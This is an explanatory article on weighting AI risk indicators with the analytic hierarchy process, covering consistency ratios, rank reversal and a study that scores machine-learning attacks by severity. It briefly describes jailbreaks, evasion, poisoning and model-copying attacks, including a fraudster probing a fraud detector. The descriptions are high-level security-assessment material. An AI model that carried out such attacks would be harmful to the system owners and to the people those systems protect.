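# Weighting AI risk indicators with the analytic hierarchy process and genetic algorithms

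## How pairwise comparisons become weights

A risk indicator is a measured or judged quantity that assessors use as a sign of how risky an AI system is. Examples include the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed (prompts meant to get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse), the rate at which the model reveals personal data, and an expert's rating of its documentation. A composite score combines several indicators into one number. It is usually a weighted sum, which assessors calculate by multiplying each indicator by its weight and adding the results. The weights are positive and sum to one.

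Composite scores are common in comparisons of countries. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), cites a count of more than 160. It says that a single figure is easier to read than a long table but can hide a serious failing in one dimension behind good results in the others. It also reports that opponents of such scores object above all to the weights, which they consider arbitrary.

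The objection has force because the weights can decide which system looks riskier. Take two invented chatbots, X and Y, with three indicators that run from 0 (no sign of risk) to 1 (the worst reading):

| Indicator | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Jailbreaks | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2. Leaks of personal data | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3. Errors on unusual inputs | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With equal weights, X scores 0.50 and Y scores 0.33, so X looks riskier. With weights of 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12, X scores 0.36 and Y scores 0.41, so Y looks riskier even though the readings are the same. The JRC's *Step 5*, a set of training slides on weighting, calls this effect the "index problem" and offers no universal solution. People building a score can weight all indicators equally, compute weights from data, or ask experts.

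The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) is a method for eliciting expert judgements. Thomas Saaty, a mathematician at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, developed it in the 1970s. In *Hierarchies and Priorities*, the opening chapter of his 1980 textbook, he traces the theory to a 1972 contingency planning problem and then to a study of alternative futures for Sudan that produced an investment plan. He thought planners' models failed because they left out factors that had no unit of measurement, and he wanted a way to measure those factors by judgement. Saaty set out the mathematics in *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures* (1977).

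### The hierarchy and the comparisons

An AHP exercise begins with a hierarchy. The goal is at the top, the criteria that bear on it are one level down, sub-criteria may follow, and the options to be ranked are at the bottom. For an AI risk score, the top might be "overall risk", the next level security, privacy and reliability, and the level below that the individual indicators. Items on the same level should be independent of each other. *Hierarchies and Priorities* recommends merging items that overlap strongly. This matters for AI indicators because including two tests of much the same weakness would count it twice.

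Experts then compare the items of one level in pairs with respect to an item on the level above. For each pair they say which of the two matters more and how much more, on a scale that Saaty defined in words:

| Number | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Equal importance |
| 3 | Weak importance of one over the other |
| 5 | Essential or strong importance |
| 7 | Demonstrated importance |
| 9 | Absolute importance |
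| 2, 4, 6, 8 | Compromises between neighbouring judgements |

Saaty ended the scale at 9, with steps of one unit, because of George Miller's 1956 finding that people can compare only about seven things at once, plus or minus two. He also tested 25 other scales on problems with known answers, and the 1 to 9 scale generally gave the best results. Items too far apart for the scale go into separate clusters, which the experts compare with each other. An expert who is unsure between 3 and 5 must give a single number, though later variants called fuzzy AHP allow a range.

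The answers go into a comparison matrix, a table in which the entry aᵢⱼ in row i and column j is how many times as important item i is as item j. The diagonal entries are all 1 because every item is as important as itself. The entries below the diagonal are the reciprocals of those above it. For example, if jailbreaks count three times as much as leaks, leaks count a third as much as jailbreaks. Comparing n items therefore takes n(n − 1)/2 judgements, which is 3 for three items and 45 for ten.

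Only n − 1 judgements are strictly needed to weight n items. If item 1 is three times as important as item 2, and item 2 is twice as important as item 3, then item 1 is six times as important as item 3. In AHP, the expert makes the third comparison anyway. The extra answers average out some of the error in any one judgement and show whether the expert's answers are consistent. They also take time, but grouping the items reduces the number of comparisons. Twelve indicators in a single matrix need 66 comparisons, while three groups of four need only 18 within the groups and 3 between them.

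### Two ways to get the weights

If an expert makes no errors, every entry is an exact ratio of two weights, aᵢⱼ = wᵢ/wⱼ, and the matrix is consistent, meaning that aᵢⱼ × aⱼₖ = aᵢₖ for any three items. Multiplying each entry aᵢⱼ in row i by wⱼ gives wᵢ, so the row's n products add up to n times wᵢ. In matrix notation, Aw = nw, so the list of weights w is an eigenvector of the matrix A (a list of numbers that A only scales) and n is the corresponding eigenvalue (the scaling factor).

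Real answers scatter around the true ratios, and no set of weights then satisfies that equation exactly. Saaty kept its form and let the factor change:

λmax × wᵢ = aᵢ₁w₁ + aᵢ₂w₂ + … + aᵢₙwₙ

Here λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. An item gets a high weight if it is judged much more important than other items, especially those that have high weights themselves. The Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that a matrix of positive numbers has such an eigenvalue, and that its eigenvector is positive and unique once the entries are scaled to sum to one. Software finds the eigenvector by multiplying the matrix by itself many times, adding up each row and dividing each row sum by the total.

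The other method can be done on a pocket calculator. It takes the geometric mean of each row, which is the nth root of the product of the row's n entries, and divides it by the sum of all the rows' means to get the weight. *Hierarchies and Priorities* describes this method only as a good approximation to the eigenvector, but Williams and Crawford (1980) argued in *Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices*, a RAND report, that it gives the better estimate.

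Their argument starts from a model of error. Each judgement is the true ratio multiplied by a random factor, so that in logarithms the error is something added or subtracted. The natural procedure is then least squares, that is, choosing the weights that make the following sum over all pairs as small as possible:

Σ [ln aᵢⱼ − (ln wᵢ − ln wⱼ)]²

Only ratios of weights matter, so we can require the logarithms of the weights to sum to zero. Setting the derivative with respect to ln wᵢ to zero then gives n × ln wᵢ = ln aᵢ₁ + … + ln aᵢₙ. The logarithm of each weight is the average of the logarithms in its row, so the weight is the row's geometric mean. If the errors in the logarithms are uncorrelated and have zero mean and equal variance, no other linear unbiased estimate is more precise. If the errors also follow a normal distribution, the geometric means are the maximum-likelihood weights.

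Williams and Crawford point out that if experts are asked how much *less* important each item is, instead of how much more, the matrix flips over its diagonal and the weights should become their reciprocals. Weights from geometric means always do, but weights from the eigenvector can fail to when there are four or more items and the answers are inconsistent. In their simulations, the two methods were about equally accurate when errors were small, but the geometric mean was more accurate than the eigenvector when inconsistency was greater. Saaty (1991), in *Some Mathematical Concepts of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, still held that the principal eigenvector is essential for deriving the weights.

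In practice the dispute often matters less than its heat suggests. Williams and Crawford apply both methods to one buyer's comparisons of the status of five cars, and the results lie close together:

| Car | Eigenvector | Row geometric means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.038 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.524 | 0.531 |
| 4 | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.296 | 0.284 |

No weight changes by more than about 0.012, even though this buyer's ratings were far from consistent. He rated car 3 four times as high as car 5 and car 5 seven times as high as car 4, but car 3 only six times as high as car 4. With three items, the two methods agree exactly. Current software mixes them. For example, pymcdm, a Python library for decision analysis, computes AHP weights from row geometric means and checks the matrix with Saaty's eigenvalue-based measure of consistency.

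### The consistency ratio

That measure relies on λmax being equal to n when the matrix is consistent and greater than n otherwise. In Saaty's proof, y is the expert's judgement of a pair of items divided by the ratio of their computed weights. Each pair contributes y + 1/y to a sum that determines λmax. This term is at least 2, and it equals 2 only when y = 1, which means the judgement matches the ratio of the weights. Any disagreement, in either direction, therefore raises λmax above n.

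The consistency index puts this excess on a common footing for matrices of different sizes:

CI = (λmax − n)/(n − 1)

An assessor can conclude little from an index of 0.09 alone, so Saaty calculated a baseline from random matrices. He filled them with random entries from the scale, put the reciprocals in the mirrored positions and averaged the resulting indices to get the random index (RI). In 1977 he used 50 matrices of each size and got 0.416 for three items. For the textbook he used 500 matrices of each size up to eleven. The RI was 0.58 for three items, 0.90 for four and 1.12 for five, then rose more slowly to 1.49 for ten.

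The consistency ratio (CR) is CI divided by RI. A ratio of 0 means the answers are perfectly consistent, and a ratio near 1 means they are no more consistent than random numbers. In 1977 Saaty suggested that the ratio should be very small, "of the order of 0.1". *Hierarchies and Priorities* later gave a firmer rule that 0.10 or less is acceptable. Neither text derives the figure from a statistical test, and critics have questioned it since.

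With three items, the only possible conflict is between the direct comparison of items 1 and 3 and the ratio implied by comparing each with item 2. With a random index of 0.58, the rule allows these two values to differ by a factor of up to about 2.8. An expert whose first two answers imply a ratio of 6 can therefore enter anything from 3 to 9 for the third and still pass.

Some inconsistency is built into the scale. In one of Saaty's own examples, on the wealth of nations, the United States rates 4 against the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union rates 7 against China. Consistency would require a rating of 4 × 7 = 28 for the United States against China, but the scale ends at 9.

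Saaty's evidence that the whole procedure works comes from cases like this one, where the right answer is known. In another, he derived weights from pairwise judgements of how much farther one city is from Philadelphia than another. Tokyo got 0.397 where its true share of the summed distances is 0.361, London 0.164 against 0.177, and Montreal 0.027 against 0.019, with a consistency ratio of 0.08. These are good results from rough guesses. But people already know something about distances, and their estimates can be checked against the real figures. There are no such figures for how much jailbreaks matter compared with leaks of personal data, so the city results support using the method to weight risks only indirectly.

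### Three risks, worked through

Suppose an expert judges the three risks of the invented chatbots. Jailbreaks are 3 times as important as leaks (a₁₂ = 3), leaks are twice as important as errors on unusual inputs (a₂₃ = 2), and jailbreaks are 5 times as important as those errors (a₁₃ = 5). The comparison matrix, with its row geometric means and the resulting weights, is:

| | Jailbreaks | Leaks | Errors | Geometric mean | Weight |
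|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.466 | 0.648 |
| Leaks | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.874 | 0.230 |
| Errors | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.464 | 0.122 |

Multiplying the first row by the weights gives 0.648 + 3 × 0.230 + 5 × 0.122, or about 1.947. Dividing that by the first weight gives a λmax of 3.004, and the other two rows give the same value. CI is therefore 0.0037/2, or about 0.0018, and dividing it by the random index of 0.58 gives a consistency ratio of about 0.003. The expert said 5 where her other answers imply 6, but by this measure the inconsistency is negligible. Y looked riskier than X under these weights.

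Now change one answer. The expert still puts jailbreaks above leaks and leaks above errors, but she rates errors on unusual inputs as twice as important as jailbreaks, so a₁₃ = 1/2. Her judgements run in a circle, and no ranking of the three risks can satisfy all of them. The row geometric means become 1.145, 0.874 and 1.000, and the weights 0.379, 0.289 and 0.331. λmax rises to 3.726, CI to 0.363 and the consistency ratio to about 0.63, more than six times the accepted limit. (With Saaty's random index of 1977 it would be 0.87.)

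The formula still returns positive weights that sum to one, even though the answers behind them contradict each other. With these weights, the composite score is 0.48 for X and 0.35 for Y, so X is again the riskier chatbot. A reader who sees only the weights and scores cannot tell that the comparisons were circular, which is a good reason to publish the matrix as well.

### From one matrix to a whole scheme

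When a hierarchy has several levels, AHP multiplies the weights along each branch. Suppose the jailbreak risk, which has a weight of 0.648, splits into two indicators, attacks in English and attacks in other languages, and the expert rates the first 3 times as important as the second. Their weights within the branch are 0.75 and 0.25, so their weights in the composite score are 0.648 × 0.75 = 0.486 and 0.648 × 0.25 = 0.162, which add up to the branch's 0.648. A judgement near the top of the hierarchy affects every weight beneath it, so *Hierarchies and Priorities* advises taking the most care, and trying hardest to reach consensus, at the highest levels.

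The same multiplication ranks the options at the bottom of the hierarchy, if the experts have compared those in pairs too. In Williams and Crawford's car example, the buyer gave status a weight of 0.09, cost 0.24, economy 0.26 and size 0.41. The car with by far the highest status score, 0.52, scored only 0.11 overall, lower than three of the other four cars.

A ranking can also change when the options stay the same and the weights change, as in a story Saaty tells about his family. His son had to choose between three high schools on six criteria, including learning, friends and music classes. School B scored 0.38 and school A 0.37, with a consistency ratio of 0.24 for the criteria. The family chose A, which was free, although Saaty objected to the inconsistency. Three years later the son compared the criteria again, giving little weight to friends and much more than before to music. With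 the schools' scores on each criterion unchanged, A now scored 0.40 overall and B 0.36. Saaty took this as proof that the choice had been right, but it is equally good evidence that the ranking of close options can depend on whose priorities set the weights and when.

Risk assessments usually draw on more than one expert. *Hierarchies and Priorities* recommends that experts debate each judgement until they agree. For groups that do not want a debate, it allows the geometric mean of their judgements as "probably a less desirable alternative". The arithmetic mean is unsuitable because reversing a comparison should give the reciprocal value, and averages generally do not preserve this. If one expert says 5 and another says 1/2, the average is 2.75. Reversing the comparison turns their judgements into 1/5 and 2, which average 1.1, while the reciprocal of 2.75 is about 0.36. The geometric means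 are about 1.58 and 0.63, which are reciprocals. A group can also derive each member's weights separately and take the geometric mean of those. If the weights come from row geometric means, this gives the same result as combining the judgements first, once the final weights are rescaled to sum to one.

Averaging experts' judgments can hide a contradiction. The two experts from the worked example differ only on a₁₃, but the first is nearly consistent and the second's judgments are circular. Their combined matrix has the entries 3, 2 and 1.58, which are not circular. It gives weights of 0.52, 0.27 and 0.21 and a consistency ratio of 0.17, which is too high by Saaty's rule but far below the second expert's 0.63. X then scores 0.42 and Y 0.38, so the group's ranking agrees with the second expert's. Only the individual matrices would show that this expert contradicted herself.

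## What a consistency ratio can and cannot show

A low consistency ratio shows only that an expert's answers agree with one another, not that the weights are right. The ratio is calculated from the comparison matrix alone, by comparing each answer with what the other answers imply. It therefore cannot show whether the answers reflect what the expert believes or whether those beliefs are true.

### Consistent answers can be wrong

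Suppose the first expert from the worked example misreads the questionnaire and enters every answer in the wrong direction. She meant that jailbreaks are 3 times as important as leaks, but she entered the reverse. This flips the matrix over its diagonal, which leaves its eigenvalues unchanged, so the consistency ratio is still 0.003. But the weights change from 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12 to 0.11, 0.31 and 0.58. Chatbot X now scores 0.59 and Y 0.29, although Y is riskier according to the answers she meant to give.

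An expert can also fill in the form correctly and be mistaken. Suppose she rates jailbreaks twice as important as leaks, leaks 3 times as important as errors on unusual inputs, and jailbreaks 6 times as important as those errors. Her weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and her consistency ratio is 0. It will still be 0 if errors on unusual inputs later cause most of the harm. An expert who marks every pair as equal just to finish the form also gets a ratio of 0, as does one who answers two questions and calculates the third. The help pages of Comparion, an AHP program, warn that some people are "perfectly consistent but consistently wrong". They compare the ratio to body temperature, because a fever shows that something is wrong but a normal reading does not show that the patient is healthy.

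An expert's matrix can be inconsistent because of the 1 to 9 scale, even when the expert is not confused. With four items, the scale allows 24,137,569 different matrices, of which only 343 are perfectly consistent, according to a count cited by Obata and Shiraishi (2026) in *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices*. An expert with settled views may therefore be unable to express them consistently. *Consistency of decision-maker in pairwise-comparisons* concludes that anyone who wants to adjust a matrix must first separate the inconsistency caused by the scale from that caused by the expert. An algorithm that repairs the matrix automatically can make the answers agree while moving them further from what the expert thinks.

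An assessor can check whether the answers reflect an expert's beliefs by asking her again a few weeks later, reversing the wording of the questions, or showing her the weights and asking if she accepts them. He needs outside evidence to check whether the answers are true, and for risk weights that evidence can settle only part of the question. Incident records could correct a prediction about the harm from jailbreaks, but not a value judgement about which harms are worse, and the weight given to jailbreaks depends on both.

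### Where the limit of 0.10 comes from

Saaty (2013) argues in *On the Measurement of Intangibles* that some inconsistency should be tolerated because people need it to learn. People who were always perfectly consistent would be "like robots", unable to take in anything that changed their view of what they already knew. But too much inconsistency makes answers look uninformed or random. He set the limit at 10% by a rule of thumb, which Comparion's help pages explain as being consistent about ten times more than we are inconsistent. This reasoning supports allowing a little inconsistency, but it would support a limit of 5% or 15% nearly as well.

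The figure still became the standard. Bozóki and Fülöp (2013) point out in *On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold* that researchers have proposed many measures of inconsistency, but only Saaty's ratio has a generally accepted cut-off. The limit varies for small matrices. Decision Lens' *What is the impact of inconsistency*, a help page for another AHP program, recommends 0.05 for three items, 0.09 for four and about 0.10 for more. *Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning* (2025) gives 0.05 for both three and four items. A four-item matrix with a ratio of 0.07 would therefore meet the Decision Lens limit but not the 2025 paper's.

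Critics also object to the baseline. *Classifying Inconsistency* argues that random matrices are a poor benchmark because they do not resemble the reasoned choices of a real decision-maker. Being much more consistent than random numbers is a low bar for an expert. *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (2021) cites work by Bozóki and Rapcsák that shows how this baseline, the random index, also changes with the largest number the scale allows.

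When experts compare only three items, random answers often pass the consistency check. Each of the three answers can take 17 values (1 to 9 and the reciprocals), which makes 4,913 possible matrices. With Saaty's random index of 0.58, 1,087 of them have a consistency ratio of 0.10 or less. Someone who picked all three answers at random would therefore pass 22% of the time, and still 16% of the time under the stricter limit of 0.05. Random answers are much less likely to pass in larger matrices, where more answers have to be consistent with one another. Splitting indicators into groups of three saves experts many comparisons but makes the consistency check much weaker.

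Obata and Shiraishi ask whether 0.10 means the same thing for matrices of different sizes. They note that Saaty first applied the limit to the consistency index and later moved it to the ratio, and that it had no theoretical basis. Their own requirement is that if we remove each item in turn from a matrix, the average inconsistency of the smaller matrices should equal that of the original. One existing measure meets it. For every three items i, j and k, it takes the indirect comparison of i with k through j and divides it by the direct one:

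t = aᵢⱼ × aⱼₖ / aᵢₖ

It then averages t + 1/t − 2 over all such triples. The result is 0 for a consistent matrix and rises with each contradiction. It is about 2.48 for a five-item example in their paper, and removing one item involved in a strongly contradictory answer lowers it to about 0.48.

For small contradictions, Saaty's ratio nearly meets the requirement. If a given average conflict among triples produces a ratio of 0.10 with three items, it produces about 0.097 with four and 0.093 with ten. Dividing by the random index therefore removes most of the effect of the number of items. The choice of 0.10 as the cutoff is a bigger weakness.

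### Weights that break the expert's own order

In 2008 the decision analysts Carlos Bana e Costa and Jean-Claude Vansnick raised an objection that applies even to matrices well within the limit. If an expert says that item 1 beats item 4 by less than item 4 beats item 5, they argue, then w₁/w₄ should be smaller than w₄/w₅ whenever that is possible. They called this the condition of order preservation. It also requires that an item judged more important than another get a higher weight.

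Bana e Costa and Vansnick, in *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, give this example with five items:

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Eigenvector weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 0.426 |
| Item 2 | | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0.281 |
| Item 3 | | | 2 | 8 | 0.165 |
| Item 4 | | | | 7 | 0.101 |
| Item 5 | | | | | 0.027 |

The expert rated item 1 over item 4 at 5, and item 4 over item 5 at 7. The weights reverse that order, with ratios of 4.22 and 3.74. The consistency ratio is 0.05, so under Saaty's rule she would not need to reconsider. Yet other weights, for instance 0.385, 0.275, 0.195, 0.125 and 0.020, would preserve the order of all her answers.

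They found the same fault in Saaty's example on the wealth of nations, which has a consistency ratio of 0.08. The matrix gives the United States a 4 over the Soviet Union and Japan a 3 over France, but the weights reverse that order, with ratios of 1.86 and 2.37. Yet these weights come close to the countries' real shares of national product. Weights can evidently be roughly accurate without preserving the order of the judgements they were derived from.

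Korhonen (2008) gives the most detailed reply in *Setting “Condition of Order Preservation” Requirements for the Priority Vector Estimate*, arguing that the condition uses only direct answers. A matrix also contains indirect ones. The expert rated item 4 over item 5 at 7, but her comparisons of both with item 1 imply 9/5 = 1.8, those with item 2 imply 2.25, and those with item 3 imply 4. The geometric mean of all four values is 3.26. For item 1 over item 4, the direct answer of 5 and the indirect values of 8, 6 and 1.29 have a geometric mean of 4.19. The second gap is therefore larger when all the evidence in the matrix is counted, and the eigenvector weights order the two gaps the same way.

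Weights from row geometric means, which Korhonen calculated as a least-squares fit, give ratios of 4.34 and 3.80, so they also break the order. Bana e Costa and Vansnick had said that their criticism applies to any method that does not build in the condition.

But part of Korhonen's indirect evidence comes from the scale's upper limit of 9. The expert's answers of 5 and 7 imply a rating of 35 for item 1 over item 5, but she could enter only 9, which produces the low value of 1.8. When Korhonen replaced the expert's answers of 9, 9 and 8 for item 5 with the consistent values of 35, 28 and 14, the weights met the condition. So the reversed order may reflect the limit of the scale more than the expert's beliefs. Saaty's advice to put very unequal items into separate clusters would have helped.

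Three AHP practitioners, Garuti, Salomon and Spencer, offered a second defence in *A Systemic Rebuttal to the Criticism of Using the Eigenvector*. They see the matrix as a system in which no single answer should constrain the result. They suspect that the condition reflects the requirements of MACBETH, a competing method that uses linear programming and has no solution if the answers conflict in this way. They also show that the practical effect can be small. In the five-item example, changing the 7 to a 3 restores the order and moves no weight by more than 0.02. In a composite score, a shift of that size would matter only for systems whose scores are close.

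Bana e Costa and Vansnick give another example, which Korhonen does not take up, that is more damaging to the consistency ratio. An expert rates item 1 over item 3 at 5 and item 2 over item 4 at 3, so the condition requires w₁/w₃ > w₂/w₄. She also rates item 3 over item 4 at 3 and item 1 over item 2 at 2, so the condition also requires w₃/w₄ > w₁/w₂. Multiplying the two inequalities gives w₁/w₄ > w₁/w₄, which is impossible. No set of weights can preserve the order of her answers, yet her consistency ratio is only 0.03, lower than in the examples where suitable weights exist. The ratio measures the average size of the disagreements, which are all small here, so a different check is needed to test whether weights can preserve the order.

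*When is the condition of order preservation met?* (2018) proves that a perfectly consistent matrix always meets the condition. For other matrices, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization Models to Meet the Conditions of Order Preservation*, derive a test that uses only the expert's answers, before anyone has chosen a weighting method. They also give a procedure that finds the weights with the fewest violations. Assessors could use it to find the answers that clash and take them back to the expert.

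### Rank reversal

Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella call rank reversal the most cited drawback of AHP. It occurs when adding or removing an option at the bottom of the hierarchy changes the order of the others. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear described it in 1983 with an example in which every comparison is perfectly consistent.

Three options, A, B and C, compete on three equally weighted criteria:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
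|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In its original form, AHP makes the options' scores on each criterion sum to one. On criterion 1 the column adds up to 11, so A gets 1/11 and B gets 9/11. The second column also adds up to 11, and the third to 18. Averaging over the three criteria gives:

A = (1/11 + 9/11 + 8/18)/3 = 0.45

B = (9/11 + 1/11 + 9/18)/3 = 0.47

C gets the remaining 0.08, and B wins. Now add D, an exact copy of B. The columns add up to 20, 12 and 27:

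A = (1/20 + 9/12 + 8/27)/3 = 0.37

B = D = (9/20 + 1/12 + 9/27)/3 = 0.29

A now ranks first by a clear margin. Nobody has changed their mind about A, B or the criteria, and the consistency ratio of every matrix is still 0.

This happens because the copy raises some column totals more than others. D scores high on criterion 1, so it nearly doubles that column's total, but it hardly changes the total for criterion 2. Without D, a point on either criterion adds 1/33 to an option's final score. With D, it adds 1/60 on criterion 1 and 1/36 on criterion 2. Criterion 1 has lost importance relative to criterion 2, although both still have a nominal weight of one third.

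James Dyer, a decision analyst at the University of Texas, argued in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (1990) that AHP rankings are arbitrary, because experts say how important the criteria are without knowing how much of one they are trading for how much of another. A weight of one third has no fixed meaning if the value of a point depends on which other options are in the list. Dyer proposed a remedy from multiattribute utility theory, an older approach in which people weight a stated change, such as the move from the worst level of a criterion to the best. In *On the theoretical incorrectness of the analytic hierarchy process* (2011), Podinovski and Podinovskaya make a similar objection from measurement theory, that AHP scores options on separate ratio scales with no link to each other or to the criteria weights.

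Saaty replied in the same issue of *Management Science*, as did Patrick Harker and Luis Vargas. Saaty did not regard all rank reversal as an error. In his 2013 article he still writes that priorities always depend on what people are comparing, and that preserving rank is not always desirable. For example, a buyer may value a rare object less after learning that there are many copies. Harker and Vargas held that if the importance of the criteria depends on the options, the model should be a network in which the options also influence the weights, not a simple hierarchy. Saaty developed this idea into the analytic network process.

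These replies work better for choosing between goods than for measuring risk. If a company releases a second chatbot identical to Y, Y still leaks as much personal data as before. A risk score that changed the order of X and Y because of the new release would be hard to defend.

Another, more practical answer is AHP's "ideal" mode, which divides the scores on each criterion by the highest score instead of by the total. In Belton and Gear's example, A then gets (1/9 + 1 + 8/9)/3 = 0.67 and B gets (1 + 1/9 + 1)/3 = 0.70. Adding a copy of B doesn't change the highest score on any criterion, so B stays ahead of A.

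The ideal mode can still reverse the order if a new option sets a new best score. Suppose option E scores 18 on criterion 1, twice as high as B, and 1 on the other two criteria. Dividing by the new maximum lowers B to 0.54 but A only to 0.65, so A overtakes B, while E itself comes second to last with 0.41. To prevent this, the assessors have to keep dividing by the old best score and let E exceed it. In Saaty's account of the ideal mode, new options are similarly compared only with the ideal.

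### Scoring on a fixed scale

A scheme that uses AHP only to weight its indicators avoids this problem if it scores each system on a scale fixed in advance. The composite score of chatbot X then depends only on its own readings and the weights. In Belton and Gear's example, option A averages 6 and option B averages 6.33 on a fixed scale, with or without the copy.

The scale must stay fixed when systems are added, though. Some schemes rescale each indicator so that the lowest reading among the systems under assessment becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With the weights of 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12, this gives X a score of 0.35 and Y 0.65, so Y looks riskier, as it did on the original scale. Adding a third chatbot, Z, with readings of 1.0 for jailbreaks, 0.2 for leaks and 0.3 for errors, reverses that ranking. Y's jailbreak reading of 0.5, which counted as 1 when it was the highest, now counts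 as 0.375. Y's score falls to 0.24 while X's stays at 0.35, so X looks riskier. On the original scale, Y remains ahead of X at 0.41 to 0.36, whatever Z's readings are.

Dyer's point about the meaning of weights still applies to fixed scales. An expert who says that jailbreaks are 3 times as important as leaks needs to know what a reading of 1 stands for on each scale. If 1 means that every attempt succeeds on the jailbreak scale, and that one answer in a hundred reveals personal data on the leak scale, she is comparing very different amounts of failure. Redefining the top of the leak scale as one answer in ten would make the same leak rate count a tenth as much in the composite score, unless she also revised her weights. The questionnaire should therefore define both ends of each scale before the first comparison.

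## Ranking attacks on machine-learning systems by severity

An early application of AHP to AI risk ranks attacks instead of systems. A security team cannot defend a fraud detector, for example, against every known attack at once, and it has few recorded incidents to show which attacks do the most damage. For ordinary software, the team can use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard that rates the severity of a flaw out of 10. According to *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024), assessors pick a value for each of several metrics, such as the complexity of the attack and the privileges it requires, and a fixed formula turns their choices into a base score. Optional metrics adjust the score for changes over time and for the user's environment.

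The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is hard to apply to machine learning. Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) and found it unclear how to score machine-learning vulnerabilities. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021), Spring and colleagues used CVSS to score a flaw in a learning algorithm. The flaw scored 10.0, the maximum, even when they assumed no loss of confidentiality. They could not tell whether the flaw was exceptionally bad or CVSS was the wrong tool.

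Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), from Ben-Gurion University in Israel and the Japanese company NEC, built a separate scale for these attacks in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*. They borrowed the layout of CVSS and used AHP to get the weights from a panel of experts.

### Splitting severity into attributes

The paper reviews 21 attack techniques. In an evasion attack, an attacker alters an input slightly so that the model misclassifies it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker secretly adds crafted examples to the training data. Inference attacks extract private information about the training data or copy the model.

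The hierarchy has four top-level categories. The attacker model covers the access and knowledge an attacker must already have, each divided into data and model. Attack impact covers tampering, denial of service and information disclosure. Attack complexity depends on how the company runs its model, for instance whether it first tests each new version on a small share of live traffic (A/B testing). Attack performance is how well the attack works.

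The experts filled in an Excel questionnaire, typically judging which of two capabilities is harder for an attacker to obtain, and by how much, on a nine-level scale. The paper reports weights for 24 attributes. Comparing them all in a single matrix would have required 276 comparisons.

AHP requires the branches to be independent, but those for access and knowledge overlap, because an attacker who can read the model file also knows the model. The paper's software, described below, has a rule that infers an attacker's knowledge from their access.

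### Eight experts

The panel consisted of eight experts in adversarial machine learning and cybersecurity, whom the paper does not describe further. The authors calculated each expert's weights separately and monitored the consistency ratio while the experts answered. Anyone whose ratio exceeded 0.1 had to revise their answers, and by the end all eight were below 0.1 at every level. Since the authors required this result, it is weak evidence of careful judgement. An expert may have reconsidered a contradiction or may simply have changed a number until the ratio was low enough.

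Access received almost four times the weight of knowledge, but the consistency ratio cannot test this split. Comparing two items takes only one judgment, so there are no other judgments to check it against.

Kendall's W measures agreement among the experts, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The eight experts' W was 0.75, above the study's threshold of 0.6 for strong agreement. This corresponds to an average rank correlation of (8 × 0.75 − 1)/7, or about 0.71, between pairs of experts. But W compares only the order of the items. Two experts who both put access above knowledge agree fully by this measure, even if one scores that comparison 2 and the other 9, and those scores determine the weights.

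The authors then averaged the eight sets of weights. Adding up the printed attribute weights gives the following totals:

| Branch | Weight | Heaviest attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | 0.393 | Model file, 0.144 |
| Attacker's knowledge | 0.104 | The model, 0.031 |
| Attack complexity | 0.238 | A/B testing, 0.095 |
| Attack impact | 0.171 | Disclosure of information, 0.081 |
| Attack performance | 0.094 | |

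The paper gives no weight for attack performance, so 0.094 is the remainder if all the weights sum to one. For both access and knowledge, the paper's table has one more column than it has weights. The assignment above follows the text, according to which the model file is the hardest thing to obtain.

### The order of the attacks

The scores run from 5.6 to 8.0. In the table, a "white-box" attacker knows everything about the model, and a "substitute" is a model the attacker trains to practise attacks on.

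| Attack | Severity |
|---|---|
| Copying the model through queries | 8.0 |
| Evasion, seeing only the model's decisions | 7.9 |
| Inferring who or what was in the training data, using substitutes | 7.7 |
| Evasion, seeing the model's confidence scores | 7.6 |
| Evasion, substitute trained on the real training data | 7.6 |
| Evasion, substitute trained on similar data | 7.1 |
| Stealing the model file or the data directly | 7.0 |
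| White-box evasion | 6.9 |
| Poisoning, using a substitute | 6.3–6.8 |
| White-box poisoning | 5.6 |

In the second attack, a fraudster sends the detector many slightly different transactions, sees only whether it accepts or rejects each one, and gradually works out what gets through. He needs full access to the model's decisions (weight 0.020) and must know what task the model performs (0.002). The attack results in tampering (0.066), and its published severity is 7.9.

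Bitton and colleagues call the score a weighted average but do not print the formula. A natural reading is to add up the attacker requirements that the attack can do without, add its impact, divide by the total weight of both categories and multiply by 10:

10 × (0.497 − 0.022 + 0.066)/(0.497 + 0.171) = 8.1

This is close to 7.9. The same calculation gives exactly 6.9 for white-box evasion but only about 7.5 for copying the model, so the paper's method must differ slightly.

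Even so, the reconstruction shows a problem with adding these weights together. An attack that required nothing and achieved nothing would score 7.4, more than most of the attacks in the table. The weights make severity mainly a measure of how easy an attack is, which explains why poisoning attacks come last. The authors say these attacks score low "despite their impact" because the attacker needs to write to the training set.

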